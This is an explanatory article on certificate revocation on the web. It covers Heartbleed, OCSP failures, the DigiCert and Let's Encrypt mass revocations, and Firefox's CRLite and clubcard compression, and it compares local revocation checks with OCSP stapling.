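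The check was supposed to soft-fail, with trustd letting an app open unchecked if the Mac was offline or could not reach the responder. This time the responder was reachable but very slow, and trustd kept waiting for an answer, as SentinelOne's *What Happened to My Mac?* explains. Macs stored answers only briefly, so most app launches needed a new one.

For several hours, users suffered the kind of disruption that browser makers feared from hard-fail, but without its protection, because an attacker who blocked the responder could still have made a Mac accept a revoked certificate. A short time limit would have avoided most of the disruption. If trustd had given up after two seconds, for example, apps would have opened about two seconds late. Attackers would have gained almost nothing from the limit, since they could already bypass the check.

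Four days later Apple promised "strong protections against server failure", an encrypted protocol for the checks and an opt-out setting, all within a year. Encrypting the checks is harder than it sounds because a Mac would need to check the responder's own certificate before it could connect securely to ask about any other, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Apple honour its promises on OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) points out. A year after the outage, the article reported no opt-out setting and no sign of the encrypted protocol, though there seemed to have been no further outages.

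Macs still check online whether Apple has revoked a developer's certificate, according to Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac*. Apple describes a separate check for known malware as encrypted and resilient to server failures, but does not describe the revocation check that way. The page no longer mentions the three promised changes.

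## Why did compromised certificates often stay in use?

Revocation could fail before a browser ever checked a certificate. Someone had to notice that a key might have been stolen, replace the certificate and ask the issuer to revoke the old one, and the issuer then had to revoke it. In April 2014, a bug called Heartbleed put the keys of up to 17% of HTTPS servers at risk. Three weeks later, most of the affected certificates still had not been revoked.

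### What Heartbleed exposed

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a free software library that many web servers use for encryption. To test whether a connection still works, one side can send a "heartbeat" message containing a short text and its length, and the other side sends the text back. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, give its length as about 64,000 bytes, and receive that byte followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory. The attacker could not choose which part of the memory came back, but could repeat the request until it returned something valuable, such as the server's private key.

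OpenSSL kept no record of heartbeat messages, so owners could not tell whether anyone had taken their keys. The Heartbleed bug had been in released versions since March 2012, two years before its announcement on 7 April 2014. According to *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, by Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, owners therefore had to assume their keys had been stolen, install the corrected software, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate. Installing the corrected software stopped the leak, but a thief who already had the key could go on impersonating the site until the old certificate expired.

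Nobody knows how many keys attackers stole. Another research team searched stored network traffic and found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug before the announcement. Once the bug was public, anyone could try the attack on servers that still ran the old software.

### How many owners acted

Issuers revoked more than 80,000 certificates in the first week, according to *Certificate revocation* (Mutton, 2014), an article for the internet monitoring company Netcraft. To find out what share of owners had acted, Zhang and colleagues needed to know which servers had been vulnerable, including those that no longer were. They looked for servers that supported heartbeats but not a certain other optional feature, a combination that in practice only OpenSSL produced. This fingerprint was correct for 98.1% of the 8,651 servers that another scan had found leaking.

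They applied this test to the million most popular domains and found 107,712 certificates that vulnerable servers had used. By the end of April, owners had replaced 26.7% of them and revoked fewer than 13%. Owners of extended validation (EV) certificates did little better. The curve the researchers fitted to the revocations levels off with 83% of certificates unrevoked, so most owners who were going to respond had probably done so.

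Many owners replaced a compromised certificate without revoking the old one. Of 36,781 replacements that Zhang and colleagues attributed to Heartbleed, only 40% had the old certificate revoked. In 4.1% of cases, the new certificate contained the old key, so a thief with that key could use the new certificate too. Netcraft's *Keys left unchanged in many Heartbleed replacement certificates* counted websites instead of certificates and found that 14% of affected sites had replaced the certificate, changed the key and revoked the old certificate, while 5% had kept the old key.

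Even before Heartbleed, administrators often kept the same key when they replaced a certificate. Up to 53% of replacement certificates reused the old key, partly because administrators sent the CA the same request file again. The practice continued after Heartbleed. In scans that ran until 2020, Bruhner, Linnarsson and colleagues, in *Changing of the Guards*, found that customers of three large CAs reused the key in over 65% of replacements. Reusing a key is harmless if the key is safe, but dangerous if the owner is replacing the certificate because the key may have been stolen.

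Most CAs could have added a certificate to their revocation lists within a day of a request. When Zhang and colleagues downloaded the lists, 95% of CAs had signed a new one within the previous 24 hours. But fewer domains revoked certificates on each of the three weekends after the first week's rush began, which suggests that revocations were delayed until people acted on them. The data could not show whether those people worked for the websites or the CAs.

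Seven administrators told the researchers what they had done. The few who both replaced and revoked their certificates did so within 48 hours. Others had done neither because they thought their servers held nothing sensitive, or because they had installed the corrected software quickly, although the bug had already been there for two years. Some met resistance from colleagues who found the process too complex. Seven answers are too few to show how common each reason was, but Dumitraș (2014), one of the researchers, also concluded that many administrators did not understand the danger of replacing a certificate without revoking the old one.

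A fifth of the certificates that owners had replaced but not revoked would stay valid for at least two more years, and the last would not expire until 2020.

### The bill for one mass revocation

Cloudflare, which managed certificates for its customers' websites, finished replacing them on 16 April and then revoked all the old ones. It had unusually many to revoke because it put many customers on one certificate and had that certificate reissued with another name each time a customer joined, as Netcraft's *Chrome users oblivious to Heartbleed revocation tsunami* explains.

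Cloudflare's revocations after Heartbleed enlarged the certificate revocation list (CRL) of its main issuer, GlobalSign, from about 22 kB to 4.7 MB. According to Cloudflare's *The Hidden Costs of Heartbleed* (2014), browsers downloading the list generated about 40 gigabits per second of extra traffic, or roughly 1,000 copies per second. At an assumed monthly price of $10 per megabit per second, that traffic would cost $400,000 a month, the figure Schanck cites. At Amazon's list prices, it would have cost more than $950,000 a month.

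The figure is an estimate of what GlobalSign would have paid to deliver the list itself. Cloudflare carried most of the traffic for free. The list's sudden growth still disrupted Cloudflare's caching system, according to the company's *Heartbleed Revisited*. Cloudflare said cost was why it did not revoke everything as soon as it heard of the bug, and thought other companies were holding back for the same reason. An issuer without such a partner would have had good reason to spread its revocations over weeks, leaving stolen keys usable for longer.

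### Why neither side had reason to move first

Revoking a certificate took work, and it helped only if browsers checked for revocations. At the time, Chrome mostly didn't check online, and phone browsers didn't check at all. Chrome had its own list of selected revocations, but it covered only 0.35% of the total, according to Northeastern University's summary of the study by Liu and colleagues.

Some visitors could remain at risk even after a site's owner replaced an exposed certificate and had the old one revoked. The consulting firm Accenture did both in April 2014, but the old certificate gave only the address of a CRL, which Firefox no longer read. Mutton points out that anyone who had stolen the key could have used it against Firefox users until the certificate expired in November. Chrome users were safe because the certificate happened to be on Chrome's list of revoked certificates.

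Soft-fail checking made revocation less worthwhile for owners. Browsers accepted a certificate if the revocation check got no response, so a capable attacker could block the check and keep using a revoked certificate. Ordinary visitors' checks still worked, so an owner who revoked a certificate before every server had the new one would lock some of them out of the real site. This is probably one reason owners almost always replaced certificates before revoking them, if they revoked them at all.

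Browser makers also had little to gain from checking for revocation. Three weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, a browser that checked every certificate perfectly would still have accepted over 87% of the certificates the bug had exposed, because nobody had revoked them. Online checks would have caused delays and privacy leaks for its users.

This deadlock is an inference from how the two sides behaved. The administrators in the small survey did not mention browsers, and browser makers had their own reasons for dropping checks, such as unreliable responders. The deadlock explains why neither side changed course better than it explains their original choices. Better evidence of harm might have persuaded one side to change, but as late as 2022 Bruhner and colleagues knew of no published measurement of how often attackers had exploited revoked certificates.

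Mutton urged owners to revoke anyway. Like Gibson, he hoped that stored CRLs would protect some users. His stronger argument was that an unrevoked certificate would probably never be added to a better system such as Chrome's list. Browser makers could improve their checks for everyone at once, but those checks would catch a bad certificate only if its owner had already reported it.

### Reason codes

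If sending users every revocation was impractical, a browser maker might have sent only those for dangerous certificates. CRLs seem to allow this, since an issuer can attach a reason code to each entry, such as "key compromise", "superseded" (a new certificate has replaced the old one) or "cessation of operation".

Heartbleed was a good test of these codes because the revocations that followed had a known cause. Only 27.1% of them carried any code, even counting "unspecified", and only 1.18% were coded "key compromise". Among other revocations, the shares were 19.2% and 0.40%. A browser that checked only for revocations coded "key compromise" would have missed almost 99% of the Heartbleed revocations.

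Zhang and colleagues regard most of these entries as wrongly coded. But the owners knew only that someone could have stolen the key, not that anyone had, and "superseded" was also an accurate code. CAs did not necessarily verify the codes.

Reason codes were still not a reliable guide in 2025. Mozilla found that about half of all revocations had no code, and suspected that some of these involved security problems that owners did not want to make public. When owners did give a reason, it was often little help in judging the risk. Mozilla concluded that the only safe course was to check every revocation, which requires delivering them in a much more compact form.

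### When the rules require a mass revocation

After Heartbleed, it was up to site owners to decide whether to revoke their certificates. In other cases, a CA discovers that it issued certificates against the rules and must revoke them on time, even if no key has leaked and the owners object.

In early 2020 Let's Encrypt found a bug in how its software repeated a required check of whether a domain's owner allowed it to issue certificates. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet*, by Korzhitskii and Carlsson, reports that Let's Encrypt announced it would revoke over 3 million certificates but revoked 1.7 million. The study covered certificates that expired in March 2020. Of those on Let's Encrypt's published list, 773,128 had been revoked by the time they expired and 297,242, or about 28%, had not. Some of these probably expired before Let's Encrypt could revoke them. Its certificates lasted only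 90 days, so any others it left unrevoked would also have expired within about three months.

DigiCert, another large CA, had a similar problem in July 2024. Customers could prove they controlled a domain by adding a random value from DigiCert to the domain's public address records (DigiCert, 2024). In some cases DigiCert had left out an underscore that the rules required at the start of the value. The error affected about 0.4% of the relevant domain checks, which came to 83,267 certificates held by 6,807 customers (The Hacker News, 2024). The rules gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke them.

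It took five days. Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, an incident report on Mozilla's bug tracker, gives the main events:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert reports the error |
| 29 July, 22:36 | It identifies the affected certificates and gives customers 24 hours |
| 30 July, 11:33 | It learns that a customer has asked a court to stop the revocation |
| 30 July, 19:01 | The court grants a temporary order |
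| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert postpones all revocations, to 3 August at the latest |
| 3 August, 19:30 | It revokes the remaining certificates |

DigiCert began counting the time allowed for revocation when it had the list of certificates, and said the rules were ambiguous about when to start. The process took about 137 hours from DigiCert's first report. Finding the certificates and emailing customers took the first 20 hours, partly because the team with access to the data was not readily available. Some customers then thought the email was phishing, and others said they never received it. Most customers had no software to replace certificates automatically, and even some who did could not finish within a day.

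The court order protected only the websites of one company, Alegeus Technologies. A federal court in Utah had granted the order without hearing DigiCert. But DigiCert had also been talking to customers who ran critical infrastructure, and once it allowed exceptions, many other customers asked for them. DigiCert had planned to refuse every request, so it had no system for judging them. Reviewing the requests overwhelmed its staff, and it extended the deadline to 3 August for everyone who had not already finished.

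An issuer may hesitate in such a case because revoking on time can be more likely to cause harm than waiting. Suppose a hospital's appointment system uses one of the certificates and its staff need three days to replace it. If the issuer revokes it on time, any software that checks for revocation will refuse to connect, and patients may be unable to book. If the issuer waits, the added danger is that someone once exploited a missing underscore to get a certificate for the hospital's domain, which is far less likely. A company that had to cancel thousands of agents' tokens at once could face the same choice.

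Each delay can look sensible on its own but make the next one more likely, because customers who expect extra time have less reason to prepare. Visitors to the sites bear the remaining risk and have no say in the decision. One participant in the discussion therefore argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything before telling customers. Another, from the rival CA Sectigo, wanted DigiCert to promise publicly never to delay on purpose and to ban customers who went to court. DigiCert replied that it could not rule out future delays or take away a customer's right to sue.

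Browser makers decide which certificate authorities (CAs) their browsers trust, through their root programs, so they could punish a CA for revoking certificates late. Chrome's root program told DigiCert that the program had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. It also accepted that customers faced real difficulties and said that this delay alone would not lead to enforcement. The 24-hour rule stayed in force, but a CA could expect a smaller penalty for breaking it, at least once.

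Mozilla's guidance at the time required a CA that missed the revocation deadline to file a separate incident report, justify the delay for each customer who had asked for one, and give a date for the revocation. The lapse also had to appear in the CA's next audit, and the CA had to plan how to prevent another. Rowley and colleagues at DigiCert read this as permission to delay in exceptional cases, while other participants read it as a procedure for reporting a violation. Mozilla began revising its policy to settle the question.

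Most of the practical preparation was aimed at replacing certificates faster. Chrome expected CAs applying to its program to offer automated renewal, and DigiCert promised to support a protocol that lets a CA tell a customer's software to renew early. A member of Chrome's team also suggested checking each domain in several independent ways before issuing a certificate. If one method later proved faulty, the other checks would still be evidence that the owner controlled the domain, and the CA might not need to revoke the certificate.

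## How can a browser check every revocation without asking anyone?

A browser that holds a record of every revocation can check a certificate on the user's computer. An attacker then has no query to block, and the issuer does not learn which sites the user visits. The difficulty is size, since the CRLs of all public CAs came to 300 MB in 2025. Because of this, browser makers at first sent users only a small selection of revocations. Firefox now sends all of them in a compressed record called CRLite, which takes about 300 kB of data a day.

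### Sending only some revocations

Before 2012, Google responded to serious incidents by releasing a new version of Chrome, which protected users only after they restarted the browser. In 2012, Langley announced the CRLSet on ImperialViolet. This list of selected revocations arrives through Chrome's update system and takes effect without a restart. Chris Bailey and Kirk Hall of AffirmTrust, a CA, had proposed such a list to the CA/Browser Forum in 2011.

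An attacker can block these updates too, but has to start when the CA revokes the certificate and keep blocking them until the attack. Someone who runs a fake hotspot in a café can't stop a victim's laptop from updating at home the night before.

Langley wanted CAs to mark their important revocations so that Chrome could leave the administrative ones out of its CRLSet, but the reason codes were never good enough for this. In ImperialViolet (2014) he described the CRLSet as "not complete, nor big enough to cope with large numbers of revocations", though it let Google react quickly to incidents like the DigiNotar break-in.

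*CRLSets*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, says the list is still mainly for blocking certificates quickly in an emergency, with some other revocations added. The code that reads the list is public, but Google does not publish how it chooses the entries. Mozilla reported in 2025 that recent CRLSets held about 35,000 of the web's 4 million revocations, or roughly 1%, and took up 600 kB.

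Google has at least aimed for the most dangerous 1%. In the second quarter of 2024, it began adding certificates to Chrome's CRLSet if CAs had revoked them with the code "key compromise", and a member of the Chrome team expected the browser to block these within 24 to 48 hours. Schanck counted 28,669 certificates in the CRLSet of 16 October 2024 and 28,575 on the web with that code the same day. The similar totals suggest that the list was mostly these certificates, though they don't prove that the entries matched. Chrome users would still have little protection if a CA revoked a stolen certificate without giving a reason.

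Firefox selected different revocations. Mozilla's *Revoking Intermediate Certificates* (2015) introduced OneCRL, a list that at first covered only intermediate certificates. These are few and CAs seldom revoke them, so a complete list is practical. Their keys are also the most dangerous to lose, because a thief with an unrestricted one can issue certificates for any site. According to Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox*, OneCRL now includes every intermediate certificate that a CA has revoked, and usually changes about once a month. Mozilla also adds exceptional cases by hand after security incidents, including some website certificates and some certificates that the CA has not revoked, so a browser maker can act without waiting for the issuer.

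Neither CRLSets nor OneCRL was compact enough to hold every revocation. Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues (2017) calculated, in the paper that first proposed CRLite, that a CRLSet used 110 bits per revocation and OneCRL used 1,928. At those rates, the 12.7 million revocations they had found would have taken 166 MB in a CRLSet and 2.9 GB in OneCRL.

Mozilla's team also objected on principle to honouring only some revocations, arguing in a post on Insufficient Coffee (2020) that this dismisses the intentions of everyone who requested the others.

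### An inventory of every certificate

Certificate Transparency made CRLite possible. It is a system of public logs that list the certificates CAs issue. Anyone can read the logs, and nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence. Google and others built them to expose CAs that issued certificates they should not have. When a CA submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate within a set time, typically 24 hours. Browsers can then refuse any certificate without these timestamps. The logs came into widespread use in April 2018 (Ristić, *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking*, 2025). Firefox began requiring timestamps only in version 136 on desktop (Mozilla, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4*, 2026), and later on Android.

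A browser maker can use the logs to list practically every certificate its users might encounter. Larisch and colleagues saw that such a list makes revocations much easier to compress, because it removes the main drawback of a tool called a Bloom filter.

A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, software runs it through one or more hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an item, the software checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the item is definitely not in the filter. If all are 1, the item is probably there, but other items may have set those bits. In a filter of revoked certificates, such a false match would make the browser refuse a site whose certificate had not been revoked.

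The builder of a revocation filter can test every existing certificate against it and find the unrevoked ones that match by accident. Listing a filter's false matches in advance is usually impossible, because anything might be looked up in it. A second filter can store these exceptions, a third can store the second one's mistakes, and so on. The process ends because, on average, each filter has fewer mistakes left to correct. Larisch and colleagues call the result a filter cascade.

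In their prototype, a server called the aggregator repeated this procedure every day (the figures are from January 2017):

1. Gather certificates from the public logs and from scans of the whole internet, 184 million in all.
2. Discard those that have expired or that browsers would not trust, which left 30 million.
3. Download the 10,000 CRLs that these certificates point to.
4. Send OCSP queries about the 12 million certificates without a CRL, nearly all of them from Let's Encrypt.
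5. Build a cascade that separates the revoked certificates from the good ones.
6. Publish the cascade and a smaller file of changes since the day before.

The OCSP queries alone took about 11 hours. Mozilla can now skip them because its policy requires CAs to disclose their CRLs in a shared database. Its first version of CRLite did not have these disclosures, and Let's Encrypt published no CRLs at the time. Mozilla's *The End-to-End Design of CRLite* (2020) reports that the record covered about 100 million certificates but could not include some 300 million others because they gave no CRL address.

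### A cascade worked by hand

Suppose the web had only 20 certificates, numbered 1 to 20, and CAs had revoked numbers 4, 9 and 17. Each filter in this example has a single hash function, which divides the certificate's number by the length of the row and uses the remainder as the position.

The first row has seven bits, in positions 0 to 6. Dividing 4, 9 and 17 by seven leaves remainders of 4, 2 and 3, so the builder sets the bits in those positions to 1. Six good certificates also leave one of these remainders and match by accident. The builder puts these six into a second row of five bits and checks whether any revoked certificate matches there. Number 17 does, so it goes into a third row of four bits, where none of the six matches.

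| Level | Bits in row | Certificates added | Positions set to 1 | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4, 9, 17 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 10, 11, 16, 18 |
| 2 | 5 | 2, 3, 10, 11, 16, 18 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 17 |
| 3 | 4 | 17 | 1 | none |

To check a certificate, the browser works down the levels until it finds one that the certificate does not match. If that is level 1 or 3, the certificate is good. If it is level 2, or if the certificate matches all three levels, the certificate is revoked.

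- Number 5 leaves remainder 5 at level 1, where the bit is 0, so it is good.
- Number 9 matches at level 1 but leaves remainder 4 at level 2, where the bit is 0, so it is revoked.
- Number 10 matches at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, so it is good.
- Number 17 matches at every level, so it is revoked.

The cascade gives the right answer for all 20 certificates but can be wrong about any other. If a CA issues certificate 24 after the cascade is built, that certificate matches at level 1 (remainder 3) but not at level 2 (remainder 4), so the browser would treat it as revoked even though nobody has revoked it.

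Firefox must therefore confirm that a certificate was in the inventory before it trusts CRLite's answer. It checks that at least one of the certificate's signed timestamps falls within the period the record covers for the log that produced it, and that the record includes the certificate's issuer. If either check fails, CRLite returns no result, and Firefox has to use another method or go without a revocation check.

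The three rows in the example add up to 16 bits, only slightly fewer than the 20 needed to store one bit per certificate. The savings are much larger when the revoked certificates are a small fraction of a very large total.

### How small can the record be?

Suppose a CA system has n certificates, of which r are revoked. The record has to distinguish the actual set of r revoked certificates from every other set of the same size. A file of k bits can take only 2^k different forms, so k must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible sets. When r is much smaller than n, this minimum is approximately

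r · log₂(n/r) + 1.44r bits.

In November 2024 the web had about 900 million valid certificates and 8 million revoked ones, so n/r is 112.5 and its base-2 logarithm is 6.81. The minimum is then 6.81 + 1.44 = 8.25 bits (roughly one byte) per revocation, or about 8.3 MB in total.

A cascade of Bloom filters needs more space. Larisch and colleagues calculate an expected size of about 1.44r · log₂(n/r) + 4.2r bits, which comes to 14 MB for the same numbers. On 31 October 2024, Mozilla counted 903 million certificates and 8.7 million revocations. The formula predicts 15.1 MB for those counts, which matches the size of the cascade Mozilla built that day.

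### Getting below the minimum

Schanck's replacement for the cascade, which he calls a clubcard, stored the November 2024 revocations in 6.7 MB. This is less than the supposed minimum because that minimum assumes every set of 8 million certificates is equally likely to be the revoked set. Some CAs revoke a much larger share of their certificates than others, so treating each CA separately can save space.

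Recording which 10,000 of a million certificates are revoked takes at least 10.1 kB if the certificates are treated as a single group. Now suppose that a small CA issued 100,000 of them and revoked 9,000, while a large CA issued the other 900,000 and revoked 1,000. Handled separately, the small CA's revocations take at least 5.5 kB and the large one's take 1.4 kB, or 6.9 kB together. The total is smaller because the builder has used the fact that a certificate from the large CA is very unlikely to be revoked.

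Clubcards also use a more compact kind of filter, the ribbon filter, which is a long table of bits. A hash of the certificate's issuer and serial number selects some of the bits within a stretch of 256, and the browser checks whether the number of 1s among them is even or odd. The builder fills in the table by solving a large set of equations, one for each revoked certificate, so that every revoked certificate gives an even number. A good certificate also gives an even number half the time, by chance. With six tables, only one good certificate in 64 gives an even number in all six.

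If all 900 million certificates were in one group, about 14 million good ones would still pass the first level. For the second level, the builder makes another table in which revoked certificates give an even number and those 14 million give an odd one. The builder has the full inventory, so it can settle every case and never needs a third level. Mike Hamburg presented this two-level design at a cryptography conference in 2022.

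By the formula in Schanck's paper, the two levels would take about 8.9 MB without splitting by issuer. So the ribbon filters account for roughly 5 of the 7 MB saved compared with a Bloom cascade, and splitting accounts for the other 2. Splitting each issuer's certificates again by the hour they expire could save more. On the data for 31 October, it lowers the theoretical minimum from 6.3 to 5.2 MB, but the labels for the extra groups offset some of that saving.

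The browser can look up a certificate in only about 10 microseconds for each file it holds. Mozilla's server took around five minutes to build a clubcard and check every known certificate against it.

Schanck compares this design with Let's Revoke, a proposal under which each CA would number its certificates in order and publish a row of bits, one per certificate, showing which are revoked. (Status lists for agent tokens work in much the same way.) On simulated data for a million certificates with 10,000 revocations, the compressed row took 12.8 kB and a clubcard took 11.1 kB. A better compression method reduced the row to 10.2 kB, so Let's Revoke might end up slightly smaller. But it would require every CA to put a new number in its certificates, while CRLite works with the certificates that CAs already issue.

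### From prototype to default

Mozilla took eight years to turn the 2017 proposal into a default feature of Firefox, mainly because the record grew along with the web.

| Date | Design | Full record | Updates in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (prototype) | Bloom cascade | 10 MB | 580 kB a day |
| December 2019 | Bloom cascade | 1.3 MB | None yet |
| Mid-2024 | Bloom cascade | 18 MB about every 10 days | 800 kB a day |
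| Late 2024 | Clubcard | 6.7 MB about every 20 days | 27 kB every 6 hours, with the best compression |
| August 2025 | Clubcard | 4 MB every 45 days | Every 12 hours |

The 2019 record was small because it left out most certificates and held only about 750,000 revocations. By mid-2024 a user would have downloaded about 26 MB every ten days, and Mozilla had never switched the system on for everyone. With clubcards, the download fell to an average of 300 kB a day in 2025, including the full record. Part of that reduction came from a drop in the number of revocations, from over 8 million to about 4 million, rather than from better compression.

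Mozilla tested the new version in Firefox 135 and 136 and turned it on for all desktop users in Firefox 137, released in April 2025. At first, according to Mozilla's *Make check-revocations mode the default CRLite mode*, Firefox accepted a CRLite result that a certificate was good but confirmed any "revoked" result with an OCSP query, so that a mistake in the record couldn't block a working site. A similar setting was still the default in Firefox 138. This probably explains why Mozilla's *Fast, private and secure (pick three)* dates "production usage" to Firefox 142, the version in which Mozilla planned to stop OCSP queries for ordinary website certificates. Android users got CRLite in Firefox 145, released on 11 November 2025, according to Mozilla's *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2025).

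The best measure of how often CRLite helps comes from Nightly, the test version of Firefox, where it handled about 93% of revocation checks. Another 5% involved certificates that the user's files did not cover, and 2% came from users who had not downloaded any files. CRLite's share could differ somewhat in the ordinary release, because people who run test versions may browse differently from most users.

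The 2% matters because a browser with no record is back to soft-fail. Mozilla's *Implement a CRLite based revocation mechanism* records a May 2025 test in which a fresh copy of Firefox 138 accepted a revoked Let's Encrypt certificate. The certificate gave no OCSP address, so Firefox had no other way to check it. A developer explained that Firefox fetches the CRLite files when it is idle, and that five minutes might not be long enough. Once the files had arrived, Firefox refused the certificate. The developer also said that Firefox enforced "revoked" results even when an OCSP responder did not answer, so blocking the query no longer helped an attacker if the user already had the record.

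### How long a revoked certificate can still pass

Local checks are only as current as the last update. The CA/Browser Forum gives a CA 24 hours to publish a revocation in its CRL, and Firefox updates its record every 12 hours. In the worst case, a browser that is always running would accept a revoked certificate for about a day and a half, plus the time Mozilla needs to collect the CRL and build the update. A browser that relied on stored CRLs or OCSP answers could accept it for more than a week. A laptop that has been off for a month starts with a month-old record and stays exposed until it has downloaded the missing updates.

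CRLite also can't check very new certificates. Logs may take 24 hours to publish a certificate, and their entries are not always in chronological order, so the record leaves a 24-hour margin at the end of the period it covers. CRLite can't check a certificate issued this morning until at least tomorrow. Schanck thinks such certificates account for most of the checks CRLite can't perform. This gap matters because CAs are most likely to revoke a certificate shortly after they issue it.

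Larisch and colleagues considered the danger small, since an attacker would have to find a new certificate, steal its key and use it, all within a day. This reasoning is fair for stolen keys but weaker for certificates an attacker obtains by deceiving a CA, because the attacker has the key from the start. Even then, the gap does harm only if someone notices the fraud and gets the certificate revoked on the same day, since no revocation system would help if nobody noticed. Schanck hopes to shrink the gap with a change to the logs that would let Firefox identify a certificate by its exact position in a log instead of by time.

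### What happens to the record in a mass revocation

An event like Heartbleed would make the record grow suddenly. Schanck considers a hypothetical CA with 180 million certificates, close to the number under one of Let's Encrypt's intermediate certificates. Revoking 0.1% of them would add about 0.3 MB to the record, while suddenly revoking half would add 25 MB. Half is the worst case because knowing the issuer then doesn't help predict whether a certificate is revoked.

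A week-long fault is more realistic. At this CA it would affect 14 million certificates, and revoking them all would add over 10 MB to a record split only by issuer. Splitting by expiry date as well would put the faulty certificates in their own groups. The CA's share would then be at most 2.2 MB, and less than 0.3 MB if it revoked every faulty certificate, because a fully revoked group takes almost no space to describe. Users could still download increases of this size, and Mozilla said in 2025 that it was working on better ways to split certificates for such events.

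### Trusting whoever builds the record

CRLite gives the aggregator a good deal of power. A dishonest or careless aggregator could leave out a revocation, mark a good site as revoked, or give some users a different file. Larisch and colleagues proposed that the aggregator publish a signed audit log with copies of all the CRLs and OCSP answers it used. Anyone could then rebuild the file and compare it with the published one. The log is about 200 GB and the check takes ten minutes or more on a 32-core server, so few users would run it, but a rival company or a researcher could.

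Firefox users need little extra trust in Mozilla, since it also writes the browser and could weaken the browser's checks directly. The inputs to Mozilla's record and the software that builds it are public, so an outsider could work out which certificates should be in it. Google's users can read a CRLSet, but they have no published rule for checking what it leaves out.

CRLite can't reliably check certificates from private CAs. Many organisations run their own CA for internal sites, and these certificates don't appear in the public logs that CRLite uses as its inventory.

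### Whether the record needs every revocation

Mozilla includes every revocation because the reason codes are unreliable. In March 2026 it set out to improve them. *Mozilla News* (Wilson, 2026), a briefing to the CA/Browser Forum, proposed two classes of revocation, "security-significant" for stolen keys and wrongly issued certificates, and "administrative" for cases such as replacement or a site closing down. One stated aim was to make CRLite smaller, faster and more up to date. The proposal is close to what Langley wanted in 2012, and it relies on the people who already choose the codes to choose correctly.

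Google is considering narrowing revocation further for a new type of certificate. Signatures that can withstand quantum computers are large, so Chrome plans to use Merkle Tree Certificates, in which a CA signs one summary of perhaps millions of certificates and each website sends a short proof that its own is among them. A certificate can't exist outside the public record, so that record would already provide the inventory that CRLite needs. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) suggests that this system might replace today's CRLs and require revocation only when a key is compromised. Google was still running a trial with Cloudflare in early 2026 and planned to open the system to more CAs in the third quarter of 2027.

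Schanck estimated that a record limited to compromised keys would take up 85 kB, based on the 28,575 revocations labelled that way in October 2024. Daily updates would be about 4 kB. Users would download less than 5 kB a day on average, about 1% of what Chrome's list used. But the full record needs only 300 kB a day, less than a single large photo. On a desktop computer with a good connection, the saving seems a weak reason to leave out revocations that might have been mislabelled. It matters more on a cheap phone with a data limit or a small device with little storage.

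### Software other than browsers

Browsers suit CRLite because they update themselves. Much of the other software that uses web certificates does not, including command-line tools, package installers and programs that servers use to talk to each other. In *Upki*, a talk about a new tool for Linux, Ochtman says that software using HTTPS outside browsers on Linux does not check for revocation, whereas Windows and macOS provide a service for it. Even among Mozilla's own programs, the person who tested Firefox 138 found no CRLite files in Thunderbird, the email program, or in the long-term support version of Firefox at the time.

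The tool, upki, makes Mozilla's revocation data available to the whole operating system. *Try the `upki` preview for Ubuntu* (2026) describes a test version for Ubuntu, a version of Linux. A background program looks for new data every two hours, and any application can check certificates locally. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, distributes the data from its own servers so that these machines do not depend on Mozilla's. The developers also connected upki to OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained the Heartbleed bug, so that programs using OpenSSL's standard certificate check could refuse revoked certificates without changes to their code.

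In July 2026 this was still an experiment. Its developers advised against using it on production machines, but aimed to include it by default in Ubuntu 26.10. Some programs turn off or replace OpenSSL's check, and each would need separate work. Developers who build upki into their own software must still choose between soft-fail and hard-fail when the data is missing or doesn't cover a certificate. But this choice now arises for a small share of certificates, and an attacker can't force it just by blocking a query at the right moment.

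## Can fresh proof of validity replace revocation?

CRLite protects only software that downloads Mozilla's record. A website can instead show every visitor recent, signed proof that its certificate is still good. It can staple a fresh OCSP answer to the certificate or replace the certificate every few days. Stapling came first, but most browsers never enforced it. CAs and browser makers have since turned to shorter certificate lifetimes, which limit how long a stolen certificate is useful but make websites depend on frequent renewal.

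### How stapling works

Stapling takes five steps:

1. The web server asks the issuer's responder about its own certificate and stores the signed answer.
2. A browser starts a handshake and indicates that it accepts stapled answers.
3. The server sends its certificate together with the stored answer.
4. The browser checks the answer's signature, serial number and dates without contacting the issuer.
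5. The server fetches a new answer before the old one expires.

The server gives every visitor the same stored answer until it expires. Visitors don't have to wait for a query or reveal to the issuer which site they are opening, and the issuer handles one request from the server every few days instead of requests from all the site's visitors.

Stapling alone does little against an attacker. Suppose an attacker steals an online shop's private key and the shop has its certificate revoked. The attacker can still intercept a customer's connection and present the revoked certificate without a staple. The browser can't treat the missing staple as a warning, because many genuine sites don't staple. Chung, Lok and colleagues found in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2018) that only about 35% of popular sites whose certificates supported OCSP were stapling in April 2018. A soft-fail browser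 therefore accepts the certificate, either at once or after sending a query that the attacker blocks.

In his article for APNIC, Huston asks why a server would staple an answer showing that its own certificate is revoked. An honest server would stop using the certificate, and an attacker's server would leave the answer out. A staple helps against attackers only if the browser requires one.

### Making the staple compulsory

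Since October 2015, an internet standard has allowed CAs to mark a certificate as "Must-Staple". A browser that supports the mark refuses the certificate unless a valid OCSP response comes with it. The CA's signature covers the mark, so someone who steals the certificate's private key can't remove it. Once the CA has revoked the certificate, the thief can't get a new "good" response.

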